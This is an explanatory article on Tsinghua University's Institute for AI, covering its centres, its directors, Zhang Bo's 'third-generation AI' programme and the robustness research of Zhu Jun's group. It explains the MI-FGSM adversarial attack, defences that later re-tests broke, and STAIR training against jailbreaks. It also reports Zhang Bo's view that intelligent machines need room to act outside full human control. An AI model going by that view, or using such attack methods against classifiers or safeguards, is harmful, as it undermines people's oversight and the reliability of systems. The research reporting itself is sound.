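# Research centres of the Tsinghua University Institute for Artificial Intelligence

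## What is the institute, and what does it mean by third-generation AI?

The Tsinghua University Institute for Artificial Intelligence (THUAI) is a research institute in Beijing that the university launched in June 2018. It has since opened several research centres, each with its own director. The founding dean was Zhang Bo, a computer scientist born in 1935 who has worked on AI since 1978. He also gave the institute its best-known idea, "third-generation AI", which aims to make AI systems robust and explainable by combining knowledge supplied by people with learning from data.

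### Founding and leadership

Tsinghua announced the institute at a symposium it held with Google. According to Synced's *Tsinghua University Launches Institute For AI; Hires Google's Jeff Dean As Advisor*, the institute planned to focus on fundamental theory, strengthen interdisciplinary work and help bring AI into industry, in cooperation with companies such as Google, Tencent and Sogou. The university's president, Qiu Yong, argued that AI still lacked a basic theoretical framework and that universities were well placed to supply one. Turing Award winner Andrew Yao became head of the institute's academic committee.

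The role of Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, is less clear. Boynton (2018) wrote in *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician* that Yao and Dean would both support the institute through committee roles. But Synced reported that Dean joined the university's advisory committee on computer science, which would make him an adviser to Tsinghua more than to the institute.

Two other Tsinghua bodies have similar names but are not part of THUAI. One is the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), which opened in December 2020 under Zhang Yaqin, a former Microsoft executive, according to Daxiang Caiju's *中国AI，一条没断过的清华血脉* (2026). The other is the College of AI. People's Daily Online identified Yao as its first dean.

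It is harder to establish who leads THUAI today than who founded it, partly because English-language pages use both "dean" and "director" for what appears to be the same post. Zhang Bo still held it in 2020, according to the author note of a paper discussed below. The post later passed to Zhang Yaoxue, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. *Tsinghua Launches Foundation Model Research Center*, a Tsinghua University announcement about one of the institute's centres, lists Zhang Yaoxue as director, Zhang Bo as honorary dean and Sun Maosong as executive vice director. A speaker biography from the World Robot Conference also lists Zhang Bo as honorary director.

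Two sources conflict with this. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a 2026 newsletter commentary, and Tsinghua's *张钹院士简介*, an undated biography, both call Zhang Bo dean. The biography is probably old, because it omits the honours he received in 2011, 2014 and 2019, which the conference version includes. The university's announcement deserves more weight because it names a successor.

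The sources found do not name the director in 2026, and the last one on record is Zhang Yaoxue. Sun Maosong's position is slightly better documented. Academia Europaea's *Maosong Sun* lists Sun as executive vice dean from 2018 onwards, and *Tsinghua's Sun Maosong*, an account of a talk at the MEET2026 conference, gives the same title.

### The first two generations

At the opening of the institute's centre for basic theory in May 2019, Zhang Bo told reporters that Tsinghua researchers had been discussing the future of AI since 2014. Daxiang Caiju dates the third-generation framework to 2015. The framework became a public programme at the 2019 opening, which Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019) covered. Its fullest statement is Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020), *Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence*, a long review in Chinese that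 Zhang Bo published a year later with his Tsinghua colleagues Zhu Jun and Su Hang.

The three divide the history of AI into generations according to what each relies on. First-generation AI, which dominated the field until the 1980s, uses knowledge, algorithms and computing power. Programmers write facts and rules as symbols, and the machine reasons by rearranging them. Their main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its knowledge came from 700,000 games between masters and a large collection of endgames. Masters who played against it also helped to tune 6,000 parameters in the function that scored positions. Its search algorithm skipped lines of play that could not affect the choice of move, and its hardware examined 200 million positions a second.

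The main advantage of symbols is that they can be combined into complex expressions whose simple parts each have a meaning, so a person can follow the reasoning. Background knowledge also lets a symbolic system learn from few examples and apply what it has learned to a new field. But chess is an easy case, because players can see the whole board and the rules never change. People usually make decisions with incomplete information in unstructured surroundings, and Zhang and colleagues think symbolic AI is still far from handling that. People must also enter most of the knowledge by hand, and common sense is so vast that the researchers compare building a usable store of it to a Manhattan Project.

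Second-generation AI puts data in the place of knowledge. It consists of neural networks, which the authors describe mathematically as function fitting. Given many pairs of an input x and a correct output y, training searches a family of functions f_θ for the one with the smallest average error:

f* = arg min E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights and ℓ for the penalty on a wrong answer. The result converges on the true relation between x and y if three assumptions hold: the choice of network and penalty does not depend on the data, the examples are extremely numerous, and they are complete and free of noise. With this approach, the error rate of the best systems on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, fell from about 50% in 2011 to 3.57% in 2015, below the 5.1% error rate for people. The networks needed only raw pixels as input.

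Real data, though, are never complete or free of noise, and a network trained on poor data generalises badly. The paper's second explanation for poor generalisation is that a network learns whichever local fragments recur in its training pictures, whether or not they mean anything. One network examined in the paper recognised birds mainly by a patch of the head, and mistook altered pictures of people, horses and beer bottles for birds when they contained a similar patch.

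The programme sets out to repair these faults. Xinhua describes robustness as acceptably high performance even in worst-case scenarios. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a system gave its output, and a system that lacks it is called a "black box". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often in ways people cannot see, so that a model misclassifies it. Xinhua's example was a photograph of a sloth that a system mistakes for a racing car, and the 2020 review shows a picture of the Alps that a network labels "dog" with 99.99% confidence. Poor robustness and poor explainability are connected, because people cannot predict when a network will fail if they cannot see what it relies on.

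### The dual-space model

Third-generation AI would combine four ingredients: knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power. Zhang and colleagues propose two designs for it. The first, the dual-space model, imitates the brain. One space represents perception and holds vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from sound and images. The other represents thought and holds symbols. Information has to move both ways, with perception "raised" into symbols and knowledge guiding perception. In the brain the two layers merge seamlessly, and Zhang and colleagues believe that a computer that did the same could fix the root cause of both faults. They name three obstacles to this.

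One is knowledge and reasoning, where they take lessons from Watson, the IBM system that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson drew on text equivalent to some 200 million pages. It turned unstructured documents into a scored body of knowledge, generated around a hundred candidate answers to a question, gathered evidence for each answer, and ranked the answers by confidence using up to a hundred kinds of reasoning. The authors value Watson for automatically extracting knowledge from text and for handling uncertainty, both of which earlier symbolic systems did poorly.

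The paper uses the example of a dog to explain the problem of perception. In a symbolic system, the word "dog" has meaning only because a programmer assigned it, which the paper calls "parasitic" meaning. People have "intrinsic" meaning, which they acquire largely through their own senses and actions. To acquire it, a machine would have to discover for itself the parts of a dog, such as legs, head and tail, and then combine them into a concept that holds for any dog. The paper argues that deep learning achieves sensation but not perception, because the fragments it finds are not parts and cannot be combined into a whole.

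Their own attempts partly succeeded. In one, they trained a six-layer network on pictures of people, cars, elephants and birds against plain backgrounds, and required that only a few of its artificial neurons be active at a time, which forces a network to keep the most representative features. Neurons in the output layer came to respond to the outline of a whole face, car, elephant or bird. But they did not separate the whole from its parts, or the parts from their sub-parts, which is necessary for recognising a dog from its legs, head and tail. The researchers acknowledge this and leave the step to future work.

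Even a machine that could see a dog properly would lack concepts such as eating or sleeping, which the authors think one can learn only by acting in the world. Their third problem is therefore reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts to the rewards. The value V of being in a state s, under a given policy for choosing actions, is the reward the system expects next plus the discounted value of the state s′ that follows:

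V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the best policy is the one that maximizes V. This method produced superhuman play at Go. But in Go, as in chess, players see the whole board, the rules are clear, and a program can easily play many practice games. The paper reports that performance often drops sharply where information is incomplete or data are scarce, and it describes the problem of building existing knowledge into reinforcement learning as largely unsolved.

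### The single-space model

The alternative gives up the separate space for symbols. In the single-space model everything becomes a vector, including knowledge, and neural networks do all the work. The attraction is speed, since computers handle vectors very efficiently. Language has to go through a step called embedding, in which an algorithm assigns each word a vector according to the words that tend to appear near it. In the method the authors describe, the probability of finding word c near word w is

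p(c | w) = exp(v_c · v_w) / Σ exp(v_c′ · v_w)

where v_c and v_w are the vectors of the two words and the sum runs over all possible neighbours c′. Training adjusts the vectors until the probabilities match real text. Words with similar meanings end up with similar vectors, and for this reason the authors call the result a "quasi-semantic" space.

The dog example can be extended to this model, though they do not do so themselves. The word "dog" would become a vector close to those for "puppy" and "cat". A photograph of a dog would become another vector, and the system would learn to match the two. It would not need a list of parts such as legs, head and tail, so it would have no such list to show anyone who asked why it had answered "dog". A small change to the pixels might also move the photograph's vector far from where it was.

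The paper acknowledges that words lose much of their meaning when they are turned into vectors, and that the features networks extract from pictures contain little meaning to begin with. Its test case was a textbook question about how many types of layer lie beneath the continental crust, to be answered from a diagram and a passage on plate tectonics. The system converted the question, passage and diagram into vectors, used keywords to find the relevant region of the diagram, merged the results and chose the nearest of three possible answers. It answered correctly, but such systems did only slightly better than random guessing on multiple-choice questions in general. That result dates from 2020 and is now out of date.

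To make the single space workable, the authors want to fix weaknesses in deep learning itself. They call for networks whose internal features correspond to concepts people use, and for better defences against adversarial examples. They also favour Bayesian methods, which start from prior knowledge, update it as evidence arrives and attach a degree of confidence to each conclusion.

Scientists know too little about the brain to guarantee that the dual-space model will work, and nobody can say how far better algorithms will take deep learning. The review therefore ends by recommending both designs at once, in a "triple-space" model that links feature vectors, quasi-semantic vectors and symbols. It credits the experiments to "our team", assigns no task to any research centre and does not discuss how the institute divides its work.

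Zhang Liqing (2026), in *院士学长张钹返校，以AI哲思赋能附中育人新程*, reported that Zhang Bo was still presenting the scheme in September 2026, on a visit to his old school in Fujian. He kept the three generations and the four ingredients but changed the place of large language models, which he now described as a combination of knowledge and data, not simply big data. This loosens the idea considerably, because if text counts as knowledge, any large language model already has all four ingredients, and only the 2020 programme's demand that the system be robust and explainable remains. He also said that such models can talk but cannot do anything, and that they need action as well, which is similar to the review's point about learning from experience.

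### Intelligence and control

Zhang Bo does not expect third-generation AI to be fully obedient. In remarks translated by Logogram, he argued that machines cannot become intelligent while completely obeying human control, and that people must leave them some room to act on their own initiative. More speculatively, he has suggested that developers could bring a language model fully into line with humans only by making it self-aware. He considers this unnecessary because machine intelligence need not be the same as human intelligence.

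This fits awkwardly with a programme for dependable AI, and the 2020 review does not resolve the tension. A plausible reading, though he does not say so, is that he separates obedience from predictability. A system may choose its own means as long as people can understand it and it does not break down on unusual inputs. The machines that worry him most are often unintelligent. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only once robots approached human intelligence, but that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was referring to the difficulty of controlling neural networks. To guard against accidents, he recommended rigorous evaluation and supervision from research to use, and to guard against deliberate misuse, he recommended legal constraints and public scrutiny.

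Zhang Bo has also warned of catastrophic consequences if more advanced AI develops "subjective consciousness". He said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves and should restrict them. Logogram's author suspects that by "consciousness" he means long-term goals, awareness of one's situation and the ability to plan. The author finds the views of Zhang and two other prominent Chinese scientists broadly reasonable but sometimes "fuzzy" in the details, though the detailed objections concern only the other two. The only other comment on Zhang is that he has some incentive to stress the risks, because he is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products.

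A pupil at the Fujian school asked Zhang Bo how to balance governance with innovation. He answered that China must put development first, because only a country that has mastered AI can help govern it.

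## Which research centres are documented, and who directs each?

Public sources place five research centres under THUAI. Three opened in 2019, and Xinhua covered each opening. *Chinese university unveils open platform for AI knowledge computing* (2019) covers the centre for knowledge, the article that introduced third-generation AI covers the centre for basic theory, and *Tsinghua University Unveils Research Center on Big Data Intelligence* (2019) covers the centre for big data. Tsinghua announced a fourth, for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. The fifth, for human-computer interaction, appears on the staff page of a Tsinghua research group.

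Some of the directors' names come from biographies: Tsinghua University's faculty profile *ZHU Jun*; the speaker profile *Juanzi Li* on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks; and *Cross-media Big Data Intelligence* (2019), the outline of a lecture at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

| Centre | Chinese name | Opened | Director at opening | Latest director on record | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
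| Knowledge Intelligence | Not established | 21 January 2019 | Not established | Li Juanzi (2020 or later) | Xinhua for the opening, Underline for the director |
| Basic Theory, also "Fundamental Theories" | Not established | 13 May 2019 | Zhu Jun | Zhu Jun (undated) | Xinhua for the opening and first director, Tsinghua University for the later record |
| Big Data Intelligence | 大数据智能中心 | September 2019 | Not established | Zhu Wenwu (November 2019) | Xinhua for the opening, CUHK for the Chinese name and director |
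| Human-Computer Interaction | 智能人机交互中心 | Not established | Not established | Shi Yuanchun (August 2026) | Tsinghua University |
| Foundation Models | Not established | Not established; between December 2020 and November 2025 | Tang Jie | Tang Jie (at opening) | Tsinghua University |

### The directors

In August 2026, the Tsinghua University page of Shi Yuanchun's research group still listed her as the centre's director. No other director is listed as current in a source from 2026. Her entry on the page may be older, since its latest date is 2020, whereas a colleague's entry includes awards from 2024. Shi has taught in the computer science department since 1993 and headed an earlier institute for human-computer interaction and media integration from 2003 to 2018. THUAI opened the year that term ended, so the centre may have taken over some of the institute's work, though no source found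 confirms this. Her entry also lists her as president of Qinghai University, in another province, so colleagues probably run much of the centre day to day.

Xinhua identified Zhu Jun as director of the basic theory centre when it opened, and his undated faculty profile lists the same post. He took his first degree and doctorate at Tsinghua, did postdoctoral research at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and joined the Tsinghua faculty in 2011. By May 2026 he had become associate dean of what Tsinghua University (2026) calls the "Wuqiong (AI) College". He could hold both posts, but no source found confirms whether he still directs the centre.

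Zhu Wenwu was probably the first director of the big data centre. Xinhua did not name a director in its report of 26 September 2019, but CUHK listed Zhu as director in the programme of a symposium held from 4 to 8 November, about six weeks later, and a change of director in between is unlikely. He had previously worked at Bell Labs, at Intel's research arm in China as chief scientist, and at Microsoft Research Asia. In 2019 he was also deputy director of a national engineering laboratory for big data algorithms and analysis. The sources found do not show whether he was still director after the symposium.

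The same reasoning does not work for Li Juanzi. Her Underline profile mentions a national science prize from 2020, so it was written at least a year or so after the knowledge centre opened. She could have been the first director or have succeeded someone else. Her specialism fits the post. She works on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as entities and the relations between them, and she heads the committee on language and knowledge computing at the Chinese Information Processing Society.

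Tsinghua appointed Tang Jie as director of the foundation model centre, Huang Minlie and Liu Zhiyuan as deputy directors, and Sun Maosong, the institute's executive vice director, as chief scientist. The university's announcement is undated, but the centre must have launched between December 2020 and November 2025, because Wang Xiqin attended the ceremony as Tsinghua's president. Qiu Yong was still president in December 2020, according to Xinhua's *Tsinghua University establishes institute for AI industry research* (2020), and Li Luming held the post by November 2025, when he spoke at the opening of a robotics institute at the university.

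THUAI may have more than five centres. No source found places a centre for visual intelligence, intelligent robotics or information retrieval under it, but the evidence is too thin to rule any of them out. Two Tsinghua professors work in relevant fields, Sun Fuchun on robot control and Ma Shaoping on web search. Neither professor's profile lists a post at THUAI, but Sun's university profile, *Fuchun SUN*, includes nothing later than a project that ran until 2011, and Ma's faculty profile stops in 2018, so neither would show an appointment made in 2019 or later.

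### Centres and departments

The website of WantWords, a project of Tsinghua's natural language processing group, describes THUAI as a university-level, cross-disciplinary research institute with a strategy of "one core, two fusions". The core is the basic theory and methods of AI, and the fusions are between disciplines and between technology and industry. When THUAI was founded, Synced reported that the institute would cooperate with other Tsinghua departments. Its centres therefore depend on people who already hold academic posts elsewhere in the university.

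Tang, Huang and Liu, whose new posts are at the foundation model centre, are all professors in the Department of Computer Science and Technology. Tsinghua University's announcement of the posts identified them by that department, which issued the announcement and sent a speaker to the ceremony. The centre was meant to "gather experts from various disciplines and departments" inside and outside Tsinghua for joint research. In practice, a professor who joins therefore adds a role at the centre to an existing job. No source found indicates whether the centre has a budget or any staff of its own.

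Wang Xiqin's speech at the ceremony suggests that the university knew it could be hard to manage a centre whose members have other employers within the university. He hoped that the centre would strengthen overall planning, try new forms of governance and balance individual and collective interests. He also wanted more cooperation between departments and more "team science". He called for the Party's unified leadership, for cooperation between government, universities and companies, and for the centre to contribute to China's independent control of key technologies. Representatives of Qinghai province's industry department and the AI company ZhipuAI also spoke.

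Sun Maosong's positions show how much the layers overlap. He is a professor in the computer science department, an executive of the institute and chief scientist of the centre. He also leads the natural language processing group, THUNLP, which according to WantWords dates back to the 1970s and includes Liu Zhiyuan. A paper by Sun and Liu could reasonably count as the work of the group, the department, the institute or the centre, so it is risky to credit a centre with everything its director publishes. A paper that names the centre, or an announcement that ties a project to it, is much better evidence.

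All five directors on record are professors of computer science, and Zhu Wenwu was deputy head of the department while he was a director. This is a narrow range of expertise for an institute meant to be interdisciplinary. Xinhua reported that the big data centre would combine data science with cognitive science and social science, and Zhu Jun promised that the basic theory centre would conduct interdisciplinary studies and recruit from around the world. The centres' ordinary members may come from a wider range of fields, but the sources found include no membership lists to confirm this.

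### Other AI bodies at Tsinghua

Since 2020 Tsinghua has set up several more organisations in overlapping fields. None of the sources found describes any of them as a THUAI centre.

AIR, the institute for industry research, is the easiest to confuse with THUAI. When it opened, Xinhua reported that it would use AI to upgrade industry, pursue breakthroughs in core technologies and train people by drawing on both the university and companies. AIR differs from THUAI mainly in emphasis, since THUAI also wanted ties with industry but put basic theory at its core. The Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua University (2022) reported in a brochure that 78% of its research team had experience in industrial research and development. Its senior researchers included former Microsoft staff and a former chief scientist of Alibaba. The deputy dean listed in the brochure, Liu Yang, appears to be the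 same Liu Yang whom WantWords lists in THUNLP. If so, AIR also shares people with the groups around THUAI.

The College of AI's work is the closest to THUAI's. Tsinghua University announced the college in April 2024, on the university's 113th anniversary, to advance the "core foundational theories and architectures of AI" and to combine AI with other disciplines. The first aim overlaps with the work of the basic theory centre and the second with the institute's cross-disciplinary mission. The college's head, Andrew Yao, is also the founding chair of THUAI's academic committee. Teaching is central to the college, which is one difference from THUAI. The college describes its task as both research and training top talent, with an interest in the basic architecture of AI and in future models of computing.

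Tsinghua added a separate undergraduate school in 2025. According to China Daily (2025), the university planned to enrol about 150 students in the school's first year and teach them AI alongside other disciplines. The school is probably the Wuqiong college where Zhu Jun is associate dean, although that name does not appear in China Daily's report.

The Institute for Embodied Intelligence and Robotics, another new body, studies AI that acts in the physical world and learns from experience there. Tsinghua University inaugurated it on 30 November 2025, judging by the date of GMT8 Press' report *Tsinghua University established the institute of artificial intelligence and robotics* (3 December 2025). Zhang Tao, head of the automation department, leads it. Its faculty come from automation, mechanical engineering, electronic engineering and computer science, according to IES's *Tsinghua University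 Launches Advance Robotics Research Institute*. Its leadership, at least, looks less tied to the computer science department than that of the THUAI centres. Its subject is also relevant to the third-generation programme, which calls for machines that learn by acting.

Other new centres apply AI to particular sciences. The School of Life Sciences opened a Center for Life Sciences and Artificial Intelligence on 24 December 2025 (Tsinghua University, 2026). In July 2026 the chemist and 2025 Nobel laureate Omar Yaghi left the University of California, Berkeley, to lead Tsinghua's new AI Chemistry and Materials Research Institute, according to The Wire China (2026). A news aggregator also reported the creation of a Qingzhi AI safety centre that month, but no Tsinghua announcement was found that confirms this or shows which part of the university the centre belongs to.

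None of these sources reports that Tsinghua merged, replaced or closed a THUAI centre to make room for a newer body. This is only weak evidence that all five still exist, because universities publicise openings far more readily than closures, and a centre whose professors have posts elsewhere could stop meeting without an announcement. Only the human-computer interaction centre has a listing from 2026. For the other four, the sources show that Tsinghua opened them and who has led them, but not whether they are still active.

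## What has the basic theory centre done to make AI robust and explainable?

Of the five centres, the basic theory centre has the most direct tie to third-generation AI, because Zhang Bo announced the institute's plan for it at the centre's opening in May 2019. Xinhua reported that Tsinghua would step up basic research in the hope of building trust in AI and preventing its abuse. Zhang Bo was thinking of uses that affect safety or security, and Xinhua's examples of high-stakes uses included self-driving cars, surgical assistants and the control of power grids.

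Zhu Jun, the centre's director, was less specific. He promised researchers a relaxed academic environment and said Tsinghua planned to host an open, high-level AI meeting every year. He also warned that progress in fundamental theory was hard to predict. Xinhua's report mentions no projects, deadlines or measures of success by which to judge the centre.

None of the papers found names the centre as the source of its research. Zhu Jun's group produced its best-known attack and one of its best-known defences in late 2017, before THUAI existed, and the papers list the computer science department and two other research bodies as affiliations. A second defence dates from January 2019, four months before the centre opened. That paper lists an "Institute for AI", presumably THUAI, among several affiliations. The work described below therefore comes from Zhu Jun's group and its close colleagues.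 It is good evidence of the director's interests, but not of what the centre has added.

### Fooling an image classifier

Researchers often measure robustness by attacking a network and counting its mistakes. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, designed an attack for this purpose called the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). It turns ordinary training around. Training changes a network's weights to reduce its errors, whereas the attack leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to increase the error. Each step has two parts:

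g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇J(x_t, y) / ‖∇J(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

Here x_t is the picture after t steps, y is its correct label and J is the network's penalty for a wrong answer. The gradient ∇J gives the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise that penalty fastest. The step size α is small enough to keep the total change within a fixed limit.

The new element is the momentum term, μ · g_t, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. Without it, an attack in many small steps almost always fools the network it was built on but rarely fools others, because the changes fit that network's quirks too closely. Momentum keeps the steps in a steadier direction that depends less on those quirks. Pictures altered to fool the network Inception v3 also fooled another, Inception v4, in 48.8% of cases, compared with 22.8% without momentum. Keeping a network's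 design secret therefore gives it only weak protection. The method won both attack contests in a 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

This attack also produced an example in the 2020 review by Zhang and colleagues. Inception v3 correctly classified a photograph of the Alps as "Alps" with 94.39% confidence. After ten steps of MI-FGSM, it classified the altered picture as "dog" with 99.99% confidence. The confidence score would therefore not have warned a user of the error.

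### A denoiser guided by high-level features

An obvious defence is to remove the attacker's changes, or "noise", before a picture reaches the classifier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first tried a denoiser that learned to make the cleaned picture x̂ match the original x pixel by pixel. When attacks changed each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, the denoiser raised the share of pictures that Inception v3 classified correctly only from 14.5% to 20.0%. The little noise that remained grew from layer to layer inside the network, until it was almost as disruptive as the original attack.

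Their solution, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), does not require the pixels to match. It compares the effects of the two pictures deep inside the classifier:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

The term f_l(x) stands for the numbers that the classifier computes at layer l, close to its output. One version of HGD raised accuracy under the same attacks to 75.2%, close to the undefended network's 76.7% on clean pictures. Accuracy was still 69.2% when attacks changed pixels by up to 16 levels. The cleaned pictures contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones because HGD had learned to add noise that counteracted the attack.

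HGD won the defence track of the 2017 competition, where 107 teams took part. It scored 0.9532, and the runner-up scored 0.9235.

These results depended on a weak attacker. Liao and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the attacks they called "white-box", which normally means that the attacker knows the whole system, were really "oblivious". An oblivious attacker knows the classifier but not that a denoiser protects it. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) tested HGD against attackers who did know, and changes of at most 4 levels out of 255 reduced its accuracy to 0%. They argued that any serious attacker would consider that there might be a defence and try to get around it. This result is consistent with HGD's victory, because the competition used a general pool of attacks, whereas Athalye and Carlini aimed theirs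 at HGD.

### Networks that disagree on wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to protect an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. An ensemble offers little protection if its members are alike, because a picture that fools one will probably fool the rest. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training, teaches the networks to agree on the right answer but to spread their remaining probability over different wrong answers. For each training picture it minimises

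L = Σ_k (−log F^k_y) − α · H(F̄) − β · log(ED)

F^k_y is the probability that network k gives to the correct class y, so the first term rewards accuracy. H(F̄) is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. The weights α and β set the importance of the last two terms. ED, the ensemble diversity, is a determinant:

ED = det(MᵀM)

Each column of M holds one network's probabilities for the wrong classes, rescaled to have length 1.

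For example, suppose two networks have to label a picture of a dog as "dog", "cat" or "fox", and both give "dog" a probability of 0.8. If u and v are their rescaled lists of probabilities for "cat" and "fox", the determinant simplifies to 1 − (u · v)².

| Network 1 (dog, cat, fox) | Network 2 (dog, cat, fox) | u | v | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
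| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.5 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0.2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Diversity is zero when the two networks' wrong-class predictions match. Its logarithm is then minus infinity, so the training penalty is infinite. Diversity is at its maximum, 1, when the two lists of predictions are at right angles. An attacker who pushes the picture towards "cat" can then exploit a leaning that only the first network has. The accuracy term is the same in all three rows because both networks always give "dog" 0.8.

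Pang and colleagues proved that without the entropy term, the best solution is for every network to assign the right answer a probability of 1, which leaves no probability for the networks to distribute differently among the wrong answers.

They tested ADP on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Under one attack, an ensemble of three ADP-trained networks classified 48.4% of pictures correctly, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. ADP also slightly reduced the error rate on unaltered pictures, from 6.78% to 6.56%. The benefit was smaller on a similar collection with 100 classes.

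In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with stronger attacks and cut the 48.4% to 0%. They examined thirteen published defences, including ADP, and got around all of them. Pang and various co-authors had also designed two of the others. Tramèr and colleagues criticised the original tests as too weak to show whether the defences worked, but did not conclude that the ideas behind the defences were worthless.

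Both re-tests appeared before the 2020 review, but Zhang and colleagues cite neither and present HGD and ADP as successes. They do acknowledge that most defences rely on trial and error and that new attacks have quickly broken many of them. They attribute this partly to deep learning itself, which fits functions to data without understanding the problem as a person would. They propose third-generation AI, which combines knowledge and data, as the remedy.

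The evidence supports their explanation of the problem better than their proposed solution. HGD and ADP, which both rely on data alone, failed, as one would expect if second-generation methods lack something essential. But the review does not describe any knowledge-based defence that survived a comparable test. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training, in which developers add attacked examples to the training data, holds up best in tests. However, it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. No defence yet combines scalability, proven guarantees and practical robustness.

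### Explaining decisions and adding knowledge

The group takes two approaches to explainability. One is to explain a network after training, and the other is to train a network whose features people can understand.

As an example of the first approach, Zhang and colleagues describe a way to extract a "critical sub-network", a small part of a network that gives nearly the same answer as the whole. The researchers attach an adjustable gate to each output channel in every layer, so that closing a gate shuts off the channel. For a given picture x, they then adjust the gates to minimise

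L(θ_s | x) = KL(p(y | x; θ) ‖ q(y | x; θ_s)) + Ω(θ_s)

Here p is the full network's prediction, q is the sub-network's prediction, and θ and θ_s are their parameters. The KL divergence measures how much the two predictions differ. Suppose the full network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1. A sub-network with the same probabilities has a divergence of 0, while one that gives each label 0.5 has about 0.37. The term Ω favours sub-networks with few active channels, since without it keeping the whole network would be a perfect solution.

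In the layers nearest the output, the gate settings differed clearly between classes, and the overall pattern for a class was closely related to the class's meaning. An engineer could use this to find the channels that matter for "dog", but not to learn what those channels detect or whether they correspond to the legs, head and tail that Zhang Bo wants machines to recognise. The review cautions that such methods force an explanation onto a finished network, and that the explanation may not match how the network works. The review credits the method to "our team", but the paper it cites has three authors, and Zhu Jun is not one of them.

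For the second approach, the team trained networks on text with pictures or video. They extracted topics from the text and added a penalty to the training objective to tie the network's features to those topics. This is closer to third-generation AI because knowledge people can understand shapes how the network processes images.

Regularised Bayesian inference, or RegBayes, is a more general way to combine knowledge with data. Zhu Jun and two co-authors published it in 2014, well before the centre opened. It builds on Bayes's rule:

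p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) · p(h)

The probability of a hypothesis, given some data, depends on how well the hypothesis predicts the data and how probable it was beforehand. Some knowledge, such as a logical rule, is hard to express through either factor. RegBayes treats calculating this probability as an optimisation problem and adds a term for such knowledge. For example, a rule that no animal is both a dog and a cat could count against any conclusion that breaks it. RegBayes is the group's clearest use of knowledge in the sense of first-generation AI, but the review reports no test of whether it makes a network harder to fool.

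### From pictures to language models

By 2025 the group was also working on the safety of large language models. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests outright. A "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets around the refusal, for example by disguising the request. In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that models trained this way are easy to jailbreak, because once an attacker gets past the first few words of the refusal, the model is likely to comply. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, to reason about the risks before answering.

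They began by having GPT-4o rewrite 20,000 answers as a series of titled reasoning steps followed by a final answer, and trained the models on this format. Each model then generated branching trees of possible reasoning steps and rated its own final answers for helpfulness H and safety S, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The reward combined the two:

R = S · H + 2S

A safe and fully helpful answer scores 3, and a safe but useless refusal scores 1. A harmful answer scores −1 if it is useless and −3 if it is detailed and effective. Any safe answer therefore scores higher than any harmful one, and helpfulness raises the score only of safe answers. The researchers used these scores to estimate the value of each step leading to an answer, and trained the model to prefer the better of two steps that followed the same beginning. They repeated this three times. They also used the trees to train a separate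 scoring model, which can choose among several answers when someone uses the system.

On StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, the Llama version scored 0.88 under two jailbreak methods, 0.15 more than the best competing training method. Using the scoring model as well raised this to 0.94, comparable to Claude 3.5, a leading commercial model of the time. The training also made the models more useful on general requests, raising Llama's win rate against GPT-4 by 13.11 percentage points and Qwen's by 6.25.

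These are good results for small models, but the re-tests of HGD and ADP are a reason for caution. The score of 0.88 covers two known jailbreak methods, and an attacker who studied STAIR might find a more effective one. No independent re-test was found. Zhu Jun and colleagues have continued this work in another 2025 paper, on correcting unsafe reasoning, which *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites.

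STAIR shares the aims of third-generation AI but presents them differently. The researchers describe their method as a move from "System 1" to "System 2", psychologists' terms for fast, instinctive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The written steps are meant to make the model's reasoning easier to follow, and the training is meant to make the model robust against hostile prompts. However, the model reasons in generated text and has no separate space for symbols, so in Zhang Bo's terms it is probably a single-space model.

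Four of STAIR's ten authors, including Zhu Jun, list an affiliation with RealAI, the security company where Zhang Bo is chief scientist. The company is a natural outlet for the group's research, although no source found shows that it sells STAIR, HGD or ADP. Logogram saw Zhang Bo's post as an incentive to stress the risks of AI, and the group may therefore share that incentive. Independent researchers have amply confirmed that the attacks are easy, but they have also broken both of the group's defences described here.

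## How does the work of the other centres bear on the programme?

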